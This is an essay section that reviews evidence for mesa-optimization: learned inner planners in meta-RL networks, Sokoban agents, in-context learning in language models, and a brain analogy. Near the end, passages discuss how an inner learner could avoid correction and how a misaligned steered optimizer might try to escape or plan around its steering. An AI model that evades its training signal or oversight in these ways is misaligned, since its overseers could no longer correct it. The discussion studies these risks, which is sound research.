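Scholl's other argument concerned the RL² network that had to find a target in a maze. Scholl found it hard to imagine a network doing this quickly and reliably without something one could reasonably call searching. But a mesa-optimizer would have to compare possible routes internally before taking one. The network searches in the everyday sense that it moves around until it finds the target, which a person could also do without comparing routes, by following each passage to its end and then backing out.

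Duan and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 small mazes, each five cells along a side, with two rounds per maze. They tested it on 1,000 new small mazes and on larger ones with nine cells along a side, and let it play five rounds in each. The step counts are averages over the rounds in which it reached the target:

| Round | Small mazes: steps | Small mazes: target found | Large mazes: steps | Large mazes: target found |
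|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 99.3% | 180.1 | 97.1% |
| 2 | 39.1 | 99.6% | 151.8 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 42.6 | 99.7% | 169.3 | 95.8% |
| 4 | 43.5 | 99.4% | 162.3 | 95.6% |
| 5 | 43.9 | 99.6% | 169.3 | 96.1% |

The high success rate is less impressive than it looks, because the network could have achieved it without comparing routes. A round in a small maze could last 250 steps, and the researchers estimated that one larger movement takes about five steps, which allows roughly 50 moves. A small maze has at most 25 cells, and a network with enough memory to explore every passage and back out of it would need no more than 48 moves to visit them all.

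In small mazes, the network needed about 25 percent fewer steps in the second round than in the first, and in large mazes 16 percent fewer, so it was using what it had learned about the maze. It might have been planning a route on an internal map, or remembering roughly which turns to take. Duan and colleagues saw it occasionally forget where the target was and explore again. In 28.6 percent of the large mazes, its second round was longer than its first. After the second round it got slightly slower, though it had never been trained on more than two rounds in the same maze. These figures come from the best training run, and performance varied greatly between runs.

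A network that plans badly and one that follows good habits could both produce these numbers. Scholl's guess is still reasonable for mazes in general. In 2016, Wang and colleagues mentioned that recurrent networks trained on random mazes can approximate dynamic programming, a method that finds the best route by working backward from the goal. They expected more explicit planning from networks trained on more varied tasks.

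### The closest candidate, but no new evidence

Hubinger's position puzzled Scholl. Hubinger agreed with Shah that the DeepMind result was not new evidence for mesa-optimization. Yet Hubinger also pointed out that *Risks from Learned Optimization* had cited the two 2016 papers and described them as "the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research". Scholl thought people might learn something about how likely a problem was from the closest existing example of it.

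The two statements are compatible. Calling these networks the closest candidates only ranks them against the other systems of 2019, and the closest candidate may still not be very close.

Hubinger's other statement is about what people could learn from watching the networks play, and good play is equally consistent with a stored rule and an internal search. The 2019 paper had already taken these experiments into account, so readers who knew it had little reason to change their estimate when Scholl's post appeared a year later.

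Scholl was right that the closest example is worth studying, but the study has to include the network's internal workings. The network's behavior ruled out the simplest version of Wichers's rule and ordinary model-free learning on the two-step task, but behavior can't distinguish between algorithms that make the same choices. In very small tasks, a rule that takes less computation can nearly always match a planner's choices. In larger tasks, storing a response for every situation would take far too much memory, so planning is a more plausible explanation from the start.

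### Evidence from inside other networks

Researchers have since found signs of planning inside networks trained on larger problems. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that suggests moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They used a probe, a small program trained to read specific information from a network's activations. In positions with a single best line of play, the probe could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. When they altered the activations for individual squares, changes to the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's current move.

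This shows that a network can look ahead without a separate search program running at the time. It is weaker evidence that search can emerge unintentionally, because Leela's training uses an explicit search program. The network learns to predict the moves that program chooses after examining many lines of play, so it learns partly by imitating a planner.

The closest parallel to Scholl's claim came a year later. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined DRC, an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. DRC trains by model-free reinforcement learning, and its designers did not build in a model of the game.

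Bush and colleagues first used probes to look for concepts that a planner would need. For example, a probe might be trained to predict from the agent's activations which way it will later push a certain box. They then followed how plans formed in the activations. Finally, they intervened on those activations to test whether the plans affected what the agent did.

The last stage is essential because a network can contain information that it doesn't use, as Mikulik and colleagues' untrained bandit networks did. When Bush and colleagues changed the plan inside the Sokoban agent, its behavior changed too, so the plan helped cause its moves.

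They also found that the plans appeared at the same point in training that the agent began to benefit from extra computation before acting. Extra time can help a planner improve its plan, but it doesn't help a player that has a stored response to each situation. The agent's procedure strongly resembled bidirectional search, which extends possible routes forward from the present position and backward from the goal until they meet. The agent seemed to extend many routes in parallel.

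Bush and colleagues describe their result as the first evidence based on internal mechanisms that model-free agents can learn to plan. The result shows that reinforcement learning can produce an internal search that no programmer wrote, in an agent trained without a model of the environment, which was an open question in 2020. The agent may still not be a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense, because the definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. A procedure that works backward from a goal must represent the goal somehow, but the goal squares are visible on the board, and the agent may have no objective beyond what it sees there.

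Search is more useful in Sokoban than in the 2018 tasks. Each puzzle can require a different long sequence of moves, and there are far too many possible positions to store a response for each. In the two-step task, one number and one threshold are enough to play perfectly. The Sokoban result therefore gives more reason to think that a larger meta-RL system with harder tasks would learn to search, but little reason to think that a network with 48 memory units and two actions would.

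Ji-An and Mattar's work is the best available evidence about that network, and it favors tracking a hidden state over the usual form of model-based learning. However, they studied their own networks, not DeepMind's, and compared algorithms mainly by how well each one predicted choices. A stronger test would borrow from the Sokoban study. A researcher could retrain a small network on the two-step task, find where it stores its estimate of the better state, and overwrite that estimate to see whether the network's choice changes to match. They could also look for separate signals of what A1 and A2 are each likely to lead to, and check whether changing one of them changes the choice. If the network had no such signals and its choice depended only on the estimate, the simple rule would be the better description.

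## Is in-context learning in language models the same phenomenon?

In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, a much better-known system than DeepMind's bandit player, also showed in-context learning, improving at tasks while its weights stayed frozen. It had been trained on a huge collection of text to predict what comes next. If a user typed a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, GPT-3 would often supply the French, and it generally did better with several examples than with none.

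In "Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control", Demski asked why forum members took the DeepMind result as a sign of inner optimization but only speculated about it in GPT-3. The same evidence should support the same conclusion about both systems unless they differ in a way that matters. Demski first sorted inner algorithms into kinds, then went through the possible differences.

### Searchers, controllers and learners

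The sorting builds on Demski's 2019 essay *Selection vs Control*. A selection process tries candidates, scores each and keeps a good one. Simulated annealing, for example, repeatedly alters a candidate solution and scores the result. It can go through thousands of bad solutions and lose only computing time. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile corrects its course as its sensors pick up the target, but it can't go back and try a different path.

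Some systems do both selection and control. A chess program controls a single real game, in which every move counts, but it picks each move by comparing many possible continuations. Demski also counted the bandit problem as control, because the player actually gets or misses the reward on every press. By that standard, DeepMind's network was a controller regardless of what it computed, and the open question was whether it also contained a selection process.

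A mesa-searcher is a trained network that contains a search process, such as a planner. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied is a good candidate. In a later essay, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski defined a mesa-controller as any learned strategy that effectively steers toward an objective, with or without search. A network that works like a thermostat would qualify, as would one that has memorized effective responses. A mesa-learner is a network that has learned how to learn when its trainers only wanted it to do a task. Scholl had described the bandit network this way.

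Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that the definition of a mesa-controller covers any highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding systems that are completely short-sighted, such as a question-answering program that does nothing to steer later events. But Demski didn't think a stricter test for search would help, because there is no sharp line between search and stored knowledge. For example, to find the x that makes 6x − x² largest, one can try many values, or set the derivative, 6 − 2x, to zero and get 3 directly. A lookup table would give the same answer without any calculation.

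Demski found a mesa-learner more worrying than a thermostat-like set of rules because it could adapt to new situations and produce clever behavior that nobody had seen in training. The suggestion that DeepMind's inner algorithm was model-based added to this worry, since a system that models the world might also model its own training and manipulate it. One commenter replied that Demski was underestimating thermostats, and that most reinforcement learning algorithms look like a thermostat on top of a model.

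The game with linked arms supports the commenter. A player who keeps the running count is learning which arm is better, but only by moving one number up or down, much as a thermostat corrects a temperature. The count can't adapt to anything else. Whether a mesa-learner is worrying depends on how much it can learn about, which we can't tell from the label alone.

### Is a text predictor less of an agent?

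Demski saw no reason why an inner learner should be more of an agent in a reinforcement learning system than in a language model. Text prediction sounds harmless and reinforcement learning brings to mind something that pursues goals, but he called this difference "completely spurious". Hubinger agreed and had long held that language modeling has everything needed to produce mesa-optimizers.

The difference still matters, however, because the bandit player can seek out information. During training, GPT-3 predicted text that people had already written, and its predictions had no effect on what it read next. Training could therefore reward it for drawing conclusions from evidence, but not for seeking it. The contrast is weaker for current language models, because companies also train them by reinforcement learning and use them as agents.

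### A weather forecaster that seems to learn

Another possible difference is that GPT-3 has merely learned a good model of text. Demski examined this idea by imagining a network with frozen weights that forecasts the weather in a series of worlds with increasingly complicated weather. The numbers below are added for illustration.

In the first world, rain always lasts two days. A trained network forecasts rain after the first wet day and sun after the second, and most people wouldn't call that learning.

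Next, suppose each day has the same weather as the day before with probability 0.8. A single wet day now raises the forecast of rain from 20 to 80 percent. Someone who thought of wet weather as a task could describe this as learning from one example.

Then suppose that a wet spell becomes more likely to continue the longer it lasts. Let the chance of another wet day after k wet days in a row be (k + 1)/(k + 2), which is 67 percent after one day, 75 after two and 80 after three. The frozen network now gets better at predicting rain with each wet day. Someone who started by treating every frequency of rain as equally likely, and applied Bayes' rule after each wet day, would make the same forecasts. So during a wet spell, forecasts based on a fixed fact about the weather are identical to those produced by a rule for learning from experience.

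Finally, the pattern itself can change from one period to another. In some periods wet and dry days alternate, in others long spells tend to end, and in others the weather repeats rain-rain-sun. Suppose there are only two patterns, equally likely at first, and the weather changes overnight with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. After rain, sun, rain, the first is 81 times as likely as the second, and the network should forecast sun with a probability of about 0.89.

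A network can easily store two weather patterns. With thousands, it may be easier to learn a general procedure for working out the current pattern than to learn each pattern separately, and Demski thought the result might then count as mesa-optimization. But the network is still only a good model of the weather, with no second agent inside it. The same is true of a reinforcement learning agent whose rewards depend on the weather, so good modeling can't distinguish GPT-3 from DeepMind's network.

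### Locating a task or learning it

A more skeptical view is that GPT-3 wasn't learning from its examples at all. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that a few sums in a prompt are unlikely to teach GPT-3 arithmetic. They more probably indicate that the task is arithmetic, which the model can already do to some extent. The forum member Vaniver also distinguished this kind of task location from learning a task.

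Demski thought the distinction was real but very blurry. Suppose GPT-3 writes a parody of Harry Potter in an unusual style after seeing a short sample. It relies heavily on knowledge from training, and it couldn't relearn the skill in an alien language with its weights frozen. Yet it performs well at something new after very little demonstration. Demski wanted to keep the term "mesa-learner" for systems with a general-purpose learning algorithm, and had "no idea" whether DeepMind's networks qualified.

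Demski thinks the answer matters for safety because a system that only locates tasks is limited to behavior close to its training data. A system that learns as it goes is less constrained, so it has more room to pursue an unintended goal competently.

Shah thought the difference was one of degree, like that between warm and hot water rather than between water and ice. Human reasoning, which might seem a clear case of general-purpose learning, could also be described as a very good conditional model, one that predicts well given what it has observed. Shah also mentioned a claim that neural networks trained on subjects such as DNA can overtake human understanding with much less computation. Shah found this believable but hadn't checked it. If the claim is true, perhaps the training procedure is the real general-purpose learner.

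The bandit games partly support Shah. In the linked game the player only locates one of two known tasks, while with independent arms nearly every test box is new. But in both games an ideal Bayesian player narrows down a range of possibilities it had from the start, though that range is wider when the arms are independent.

Large differences in degree still have effects that experiments can detect. Suppose a network has trained only on the rules y = 2x and y = 5x, and its prompt contains the example x = 1, y = 3. When asked about x = 4, a network that can only locate a task from its training will probably answer 8, using the nearest rule it knows, while a network that can learn a new rule will answer 12. Raventós and colleagues found that training on more tasks moved networks from the first kind of answer to the second.

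Researchers can run a similar test on language models by reversing labels. They put film reviews in a prompt, mark the favorable ones "negative" and the unfavorable ones "positive", and ask for the label of another review. A model that has merely recognized the task of judging reviews will use the words in their ordinary sense. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues found that small models mostly did this, while large ones were much more likely to follow the reversed labels. So the large models learned something from the examples that contradicted what they had learned in training, although swapping two known labels is a small thing to learn.

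### Can a transformer do without recurrent memory?

DeepMind's networks were recurrent, while GPT-3 was a transformer, which predicts each new word from all the text in its input. In each of its layers, an operation called attention combines information from earlier positions in the text, giving some positions more weight than others.

The natural argument for requiring recurrence is that a learner without memory can't store what it has learned. Demski answered that GPT-3 reconstructs this information from the text at every step, and asked why that should matter if the results are the same. Botvinick's conditions didn't require recurrence either.

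A transformer could quite easily play the linked game without recurrence. It could score each past press as +1 if the outcome favored the left arm and −1 if it favored the right, then use attention to average the scores. If seven outcomes favor the left and three the right, the average is 0.4, and a positive average means the left arm is probably better. The transformer would press the same arms as the recurrent network, but it would recompute the average from all past presses each time instead of keeping a running count.

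One commenter argued that a large enough transformer that sees the full history can compute whatever any recurrent network stores, because what the network stores is a function of that history. A critic replied that this fails when computing power is limited, and offered a game as a counterexample.

The game uses a one-way function f, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The usual example is multiplying two large primes. Player A secretly writes down a string of bits, x. Player B then announces a string y, followed by a string z. If f(z) does not equal y, A gets the full reward of 1. Otherwise, A gets only the fraction of bits on which x and z agree. B wants to minimize A's reward.

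B's best strategy is to choose z at random, announce f(z), and then announce z. Because A can't predict z, about half the bits will match and A will average 0.5. A recurrent network can play this way by keeping z in memory between the two announcements. A transformer would have only f(z) in its history and would have to invert f to recover z.

The critic soon realized that if the random bits behind B's choice appear in the input, the transformer can read them again and recalculate z. So the counterexample works only if the transformer has no access to the randomness behind its own earlier choice. When the argument continued, the critic said they had already conceded that transformers are no worse than recurrent networks in this sense.

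Another commenter saw a more practical difference in that a recurrent network controls its memory, while GPT-3 had no control over its history. That is true when a model reads somebody else's text, but when it writes, its own words become part of the history, so it can store information there. It can also spread a long calculation over many words, which helps because a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many successive steps it can carry out before producing each word.

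### Gradient descent inside a transformer

A transformer can therefore learn within its input, at least in principle. Researchers then asked how it might do so. According to MIT's *Solving a machine-learning mystery*, many scientists believed that a model such as GPT-3 repeats patterns from its training data when it sees examples of a supposedly new task. The MIT researcher Ekin Akyürek suspected that such models actually learn new tasks.

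In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues described a specific mechanism. Suppose the hidden rule is y = wx and the prompt contains two examples, x = 1 with y = 3 and x = 2 with y = 6. Gradient descent can start from w = 0 and adjust w to reduce the squared error on the examples. With N examples and a learning rate η, the first step gives

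w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

Here the sum is 3 + 12 = 15. With η = 0.4, w becomes 0.2 × 15 = 3, which is the right rule, and the prediction for x = 5 is 15. The prediction for any new x can also be written as

(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx).

This is a sum of the known answers, each weighted by the product of its input and the new input. A simplified form of attention calculates this kind of weighted sum. One layer can therefore produce the same prediction as a step of gradient descent without changing the network's weights. More layers can carry out more steps.

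Von Oswald and colleagues then trained small transformers on many problems of this kind. One-layer networks made predictions that closely matched those from a single step of gradient descent, and deeper networks matched several steps of a somewhat improved version. The researchers called the trained networks mesa-optimizers.

These networks do more than choose from a list of stored rules, because they can work out coefficients that did not appear in training. But like DeepMind's networks, they were trained on a long series of closely related problems, and their procedure is suited to that family. It is doubtful that they are mesa-optimizers in the strict sense of Hubinger and colleagues, because a single layer evaluates a formula without comparing candidate rules, and the only objective is to fit the examples in the prompt. The experiments also don't show what happens in a large model trained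 on ordinary text.

Some research on language models looks more like task location. Researchers can take a representation of a task from a model's activations while it reads examples, then insert it while the model reads a prompt with no examples or instructions, and the model performs the task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) studies how these representations form and finds that they are more spread out when a task has several parts or requires the model to keep track of a changing state. If inserting a small pattern of activity can produce a skill, most of that skill must already be in the weights. But a newly learned quantity, such as w = 3, might transfer in the same way, so successful transfer doesn't rule out learning.

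### Do language models learn from rewards?

Translation examples and regression problems include the correct answers. The bandit player saw only its own actions and the resulting rewards, and researchers have recently given language models the same kind of information.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, had models attempt the same problem repeatedly. Each new prompt contained the earlier attempts, each followed by a number labeled as its reward, and an instruction to try something different or to build on the best attempts. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, such as (7 − 8/8) × 4 from 4, 7, 8 and 8. GPT-4.1 both played the game and supplied the rewards, rating each step from 0 to 3 by how likely it was to lead to 24.

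Over 50 attempts, the model solved 90 percent of 100 problems at least once. Independent attempts solved 49 percent, even though the researchers used the true answers to pick out any success. The instruction to vary the attempts could explain part of the gap, so Song and colleagues also tested that instruction without rewards, and the model did significantly worse.

In another test, models tried to reproduce the abstracts of papers published after their training data ended. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording appeared in the attempt. Scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while those from other methods soon leveled off. The models can't have remembered these abstracts, so this is better evidence that they acquired new information. However, they could already write an abstract, and the information they gained was about one particular text.

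In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the reward more directly by altering or removing it. They gave models programming problems and simulated science experiments, again with earlier attempts in the prompt. In some runs they reversed the rewards, so that the worst attempts had the highest scores. In others they used random rewards or none. A model with 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) improved over repeated attempts in every case. Reversed rewards made it slightly worse on the programming problems, but it still did much better than without any earlier attempts.

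They then gave six models fixed sets of five earlier attempts and changed only the rewards. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement over working without examples. In 133 the model improved, but true rewards were no better than random or reversed ones. True rewards beat both in only 14. That figure may understate the effect, because ties counted against true rewards. If all three kinds of reward were equally useful and there were no ties, true rewards should have come first in at least a third of the 147 cases with improvement, so ties must have been common.

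A further experiment traces much of the improvement to imitation. Without examples, the 9-billion-parameter model produced a particular low-scoring program in 0.7 percent of its attempts. It did so in 3.1 percent when the prompt contained that program without a reward, and in 2.5 percent when the prompt also gave the program's true low reward. So the model responded to rewards in the right direction, but weakly. Moving the best program to the end of the prompt had a much larger effect, raising the share of exact repeats from 3 to 13.2 percent.

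The content of the attempts also mattered surprisingly little. On one set of programming problems, the average score was 0.245 with the model's own earlier attempts in the prompt and 0.243 when Kwon and colleagues shuffled the lines of those attempts. It fell to 0.122 with attempts at a different problem. Examples that help even when scrambled or wrongly scored probably show the model what kind of answer to give, which is closer to task location than to learning from reward.

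The two teams' results conflict partly because their experiments differed. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 its whole history in the Game of 24 and found that keeping only the last three attempts hurt performance. Kwon and colleagues showed their models at most ten of the attempts so far, chosen at random, and tested no model with more than 100 billion parameters. Larger models follow reversed labels more readily, so they may also make better use of rewards. In a 32-billion-parameter model, Song and colleagues found that 29 percent of the attention units they examined weighted an attempt differently depending on its reward, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. This shows that the model registers rewards, as Kwon and colleagues agree, but not how much rewards affect its next attempt.

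DeepMind's network, by contrast, needed its reward input, because rewards were its only information about which arm was better. A language model working on a program can draw on what it learned about programming in training. Bandit problems would allow a fairer comparison. Song and colleagues note that language models in earlier studies of such problems often needed artificial help and still did worse than standard algorithms, whereas DeepMind's best networks had beaten two such algorithms.

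## Does the comparison with the brain point to inner learners with goals of their own?

Demski compared DeepMind's network with a language model, while Scholl compared it with the human brain, which in 2020 was the only known general intelligence. If the 2018 theory is right, dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then carries out a second, faster kind of learning. Scholl took this to mean that the brain probably contains a mesa-optimizer. If so, mesa-optimizers might be a normal part of general intelligence rather than an oddity of small game-playing networks.

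This left Scholl wondering why people don't regularly suffer catastrophic conflicts between the prefrontal cortex and the dopamine system that trains it. Safety researchers expected inner alignment to be difficult, and nobody had worked on it for the brain.

The theory alone doesn't establish that the prefrontal cortex is a mesa-optimizer. It describes a network that learns quickly from rewards, but a running count of rewards can do that too. To be a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense, the prefrontal cortex would also have to search over options using an objective represented inside it. People make plans, so some part of the brain presumably searches, but that doesn't mean dopamine-driven learning produced that part.

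### Evolution and dopamine as trainers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied to Scholl that humanity as a whole is a catastrophic inner alignment failure, since few people could define what evolution selected them for, let alone pursue it. Scholl agreed, but had meant conflicts within a single mind, and suggested that such a conflict might count as "catastrophic" if it killed the person.

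The two comparisons involve different trainers:

| | Evolution | Dopamine, in the 2018 theory |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Genes, which build brains | Connections in one person's brain |
| What it favors | Leaving more copies of the genes | Actions that bring more reward than expected |
| When it acts | Over generations | Throughout life |

A person can act against what evolution selected for without acting against what their dopamine system reinforces, or the reverse. A couple who use contraception prevent the reproduction that made pleasurable sex an evolutionary advantage, but they still get the pleasure, so they needn't be in conflict with their dopamine systems. Someone who turns down a pleasurable drug gives up a reward that dopamine would have reinforced, and may well leave more descendants as a result.

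Yudkowsky's example therefore supports the general claim that a training process can produce capable agents with different goals, but it provides little evidence about whether dopamine has done this inside each person. Evolution also cannot correct someone who is already alive, whereas dopamine can alter a person's habits within minutes.

### Why conflict might be rare or hard to see

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI safety and psychology, suggested that brains avoid catastrophes because the outer learner never stops correcting the inner one. If the prefrontal cortex began to pursue something unrewarding, dopamine would weaken the behavior before it went very far. In DeepMind's experiment, the outer algorithm could no longer respond to what the network did once the researchers froze the weights.

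Demski saw two weaknesses in this reassurance. One is that a misaligned inner learner could still function well and be good at getting what it wanted. An observer might see only an ambitious person, with no sign of inner conflict, so the absence of visible breakdowns is weak evidence of alignment. But this also makes the idea of misaligned inner learners hard to test, since both breakdowns and ordinary competent behavior would fit it.

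The other weakness is that an inner learner could avoid being corrected. Demski's example was an ascetic, who avoids pleasures and so never has the experiences that would change their values. Dopamine can reinforce a taste for rich food only if the person eats some. Similarly, a player in the bandit games who never presses the right-hand button gets no evidence about it, however often it would have given a reward.

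The running-count player facing independent arms might avoid the better arm only because of a wrong inference. The ascetic expects the pleasure to be real and avoids it anyway to protect a goal, which would be much stronger evidence of a separate objective. But fasting and prayer may bring calm or the respect of others, and dopamine could be reinforcing those rewards. To show that the ascetic's goal conflicts with what the dopamine system rewards, one would have to know what that system was rewarding.

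Anorexia is another possible example, and it meets Scholl's standard because some people die of it. But it has genetic and bodily causes as well as psychological ones, so it may not come from a goal that the prefrontal cortex learned. Restricting food may also become rewarding in itself, in which case the two systems would be working together. Anorexia is also uncommon, and Scholl was asking why such conflicts don't happen regularly.

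### A built-in learner that rewards steer

A month before Scholl's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had proposed a different way to describe the brain. His *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (2020) distinguishes two ways of making a capable optimizer. A mesa-optimizer comes out of training, probably after millions of episodes. In a steered optimizer, programmers write the inner algorithm themselves. This algorithm learns, builds a model of the world, plans and acts, all without being reset. A second system monitors it as it runs and sends it rewards. The inner algorithm learns what predicts those rewards and adopts that as a goal.

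In Byrnes's rough picture of the brain, the inner learner is centered on the neocortex, the folded outer layer that includes the prefrontal cortex, and other parts of the brain steer it. For example, a person who tries a new food and loves it has acquired a new goal, and may plan a trip to a different shop to get more. On this view, evolution found the basic learning and planning algorithm by searching, and genes supply it. Dopamine only influences which goals an already working planner acquires.

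If Byrnes is right, people can still have inner conflicts, but the brain gives much less support to Scholl's other worry, because it would no longer be an example of reward learning producing a planner that nothing had specified in advance. The search over algorithms would have happened during evolution, which took far longer than one lifetime and tested whole animals.

Byrnes's example of inner misalignment is a person who avoids a drug for fear of becoming addicted. Suppose an alien had designed the human brain so that people would take the drug, and had built in a mechanism that makes anyone who tries it want more. A person who understands the mechanism can defeat it by never trying the drug, because thinking about it doesn't create the craving. Byrnes adds that nearly every productivity trick is a way of manipulating one's own future rewards. These examples are close to Demski's ascetic,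 and they require a person to predict how an experience would change their goals and to prefer the goals they have now.

In the comments, Pongo pointed out that a misaligned steered optimizer would have reason to escape its steering as soon as possible, so it might make a clumsy attempt while still weak. Byrnes hoped so but didn't want to rely on it, because by the time such a system understood the signals steering it, it might already be able to plan around them.

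Byrnes also doubted that a competitive optimizer of this kind would form without anyone programming it. A later essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues that automated search is best at producing algorithms that run quickly and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier, for example, can run thousands of times a second and has to capture details such as the shapes and colors of trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run, so testing millions of them is impractical, and they rest on fairly simple principles that people can work out. Byrnes expected a learner that emerged as a black box to run far more slowly than one that engineers understood.

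Byrnes noted that, as far as he knew, automated methods had not produced a leading learning algorithm from scratch. Oh and colleagues found one this way in 2025, which weakens his general argument. But they had set out to find it, so their success doesn't show that a complete planner with goals of its own will emerge when nobody is looking for one.

### Changing the dopamine signal with frozen weights

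Simulation 6 in the 2018 paper bears on what the inner algorithm pursues. In it, Wang and colleagues imitated a study in which researchers blocked or triggered dopamine release in rats. The rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that sometimes gave a large reward. When the researchers blocked dopamine as food arrived from one lever, the rats came to choose that lever less. When they triggered dopamine after the risky lever gave no food, the rats chose it more.

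The usual explanation is that dopamine changed the connections in the rats' brains. Wang and colleagues proposed that it might also carry information to the prefrontal network about how well the last choice turned out. If so, a false signal could change the next choice without changing any connections.

To test whether this could work, they split the agent into two networks with 48 memory units each. The critic received the rewards. The actor, which chose the levers, received its last action and the prediction error but not the reward itself. The safe lever always gave a reward of 1. The risky lever gave a reward of 4 with a probability of 0.125 in some episodes and 0.5 in others, for an average of 0.5 or 2 per pull. Each episode began with five forced pulls of each lever, followed by 20 free choices.

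After about 67,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the weights and altered the prediction errors before they reached the actor. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 2 and the risky lever pays 4. The error is 4 − 2 = 2. In one condition, they subtracted 4 from it, which left −2. Apart from any change in the critic's forecast of later rewards, this is the error the actor would have received if the lever had paid nothing. In another condition, they subtracted 1 whenever the actor chose the safe lever, which hid its reward in the same way. In a third, they added 1 after a failed risky pull, as if the lever had paid 1.

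The actor's preferences shifted in the same directions as the rats', even though the weights were frozen. This shows that a dopamine-like signal can influence choices through activity alone, but not that it did so in the rats.

This result fits either an inner algorithm that pursues reward or one that pursues the prediction-error signal. The altered signal led the actor to turn away from a lever that was still delivering rewards, but an actor trying to get as much reward as possible would have made the same mistake. The prediction error was its only information about what the levers had delivered, and that information had always been accurate during training. The actor had no way to detect that someone had begun to alter the signal.

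The running count for the linked bandit game would fail in the same way. If an experimenter reported every reward on the left arm as a failure, the count would move toward the right arm even when the left was better. This error wouldn't show that the count had a goal of its own, because the count is a rule for using evidence and the evidence was false.

Different training could probably have changed the actor's response. Suppose a light had come on during training whenever a signal was false, while the outer algorithm still used the true rewards. A network that ignored the signal when the light was on would have earned more, so training would have favored ignoring it. The actor's reliance on the signal reflects its training conditions. An experiment could show an independent goal only if the network had accurate information about the rewards, could get them, and still consistently worked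 toward something else. Simulation 6 couldn't show this because it took away the accurate information.

### What animal experiments have found since

The best support for the theory's division between slow and fast learning comes from *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023). The orbitofrontal cortex is a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. Mice licked one of two spouts for water, and the better spout changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of training, the mice got better at using recent rewards to choose between them.

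The researchers gave five mice a light-activated protein that blocks the strengthening of connections between neurons. They switched on the light for three seconds after every choice, over 30 daily sessions. These mice took longer to learn the task than five control mice. The researchers found no change in performance when they used the same method on mice that had already mastered the task. They also silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of expert mice between choices on about 13 percent of trials. On those trials, the mice almost completely stopped using their reward history, but they mostly recovered on the trials that followed.

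Changes in the connections between neurons helped the mice learn how to use rewards, and once they had learned, activity in the same region was enough to use them from one trial to the next. This is what the theory predicts. Hattori and colleagues caution that their method blocks only one kind of change in connections, so another kind might still contribute to the fast learning. Scholl's argument also depends on dopamine driving the slow learning, which they didn't test.

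Part of this is hard to reconcile with an earlier study of rats. In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022) concluded that the orbitofrontal cortex has a role in updating values but not in using them to choose. In the mice, however, silencing the region only in the seconds before a choice weakened the influence of past rewards. The studies used different animals and tasks, which may explain the disagreement.

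Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) posed a more direct challenge in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*. They trained mice on a version of the two-step task in which one hidden variable determined which of two ports was more likely to give a reward. Some of their results support the 2018 theory. When a mouse had just been rewarded at one port, its dopamine response on reaching the other port was lower. The dopamine signal therefore reflected knowledge that the two ports were linked, as in DeepMind's simulations.

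The researchers then activated or inhibited dopamine neurons when the mice learned the outcome of a trial. This had no effect on the mice's later choices, although real rewards strongly affected those choices. If dopamine had carried information about the last outcome to the prefrontal cortex, false signals should have changed what the mice did next, as they did in simulation 6.

This doesn't refute meta-RL as a whole. Wang and colleagues had allowed that the prefrontal cortex might learn about rewards through the senses, and in this experiment a sound signaled to the mice whether they had won. But simulation 6 can't be a general account of how dopamine affects choices. It may still be right about the rats with the two levers, whose task and training were different.

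Blanco-Pozo and colleagues could reproduce their results with a model that divides the work differently. In it, the cortex learns to predict what the animal will observe next, and in doing so tracks the hidden variable. The basal ganglia, a group of deeper structures that includes the striatum, use dopamine to learn which action is best in each situation. The model is much like the latent-state player that Akam simulated in 2015.

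If real brains work like this model, the cortex supplies information to a system that dopamine trains, but dopamine does not train the cortex itself to get rewards. Scholl's argument would then rest on a false premise, and the cortex would not be a mesa-optimizer trained by dopamine. The mouse experiments of Hattori and colleagues are compatible with this, because errors in predicting observations could have driven the changes in connections that the experiments blocked. Neither study establishes what trains the cortex.

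It is also unclear what dopamine trains for. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) describes recent findings that have challenged the simple view of dopamine as a reward prediction error. Some theories now treat it as a more general error signal that also covers things like movement and salience (how much an event stands out). If so, there may be no single objective for judging whether the prefrontal cortex is aligned.

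Newer recordings show how far the inner procedure can depart from repeating whatever was rewarded. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) had four rats look for food in a maze with three patches. After the rats learned which patches were most rewarding, the researchers made each patch run down while a rat stayed in it and recover once the rat left. Early on, a reward shifted the rats' prefrontal activity toward staying, but after several days the activity shifted toward leaving, even after a reward. In three of the four rats, the activity also came to reflect a patch's recovery before the rat had found out whether the patch would give a reward.

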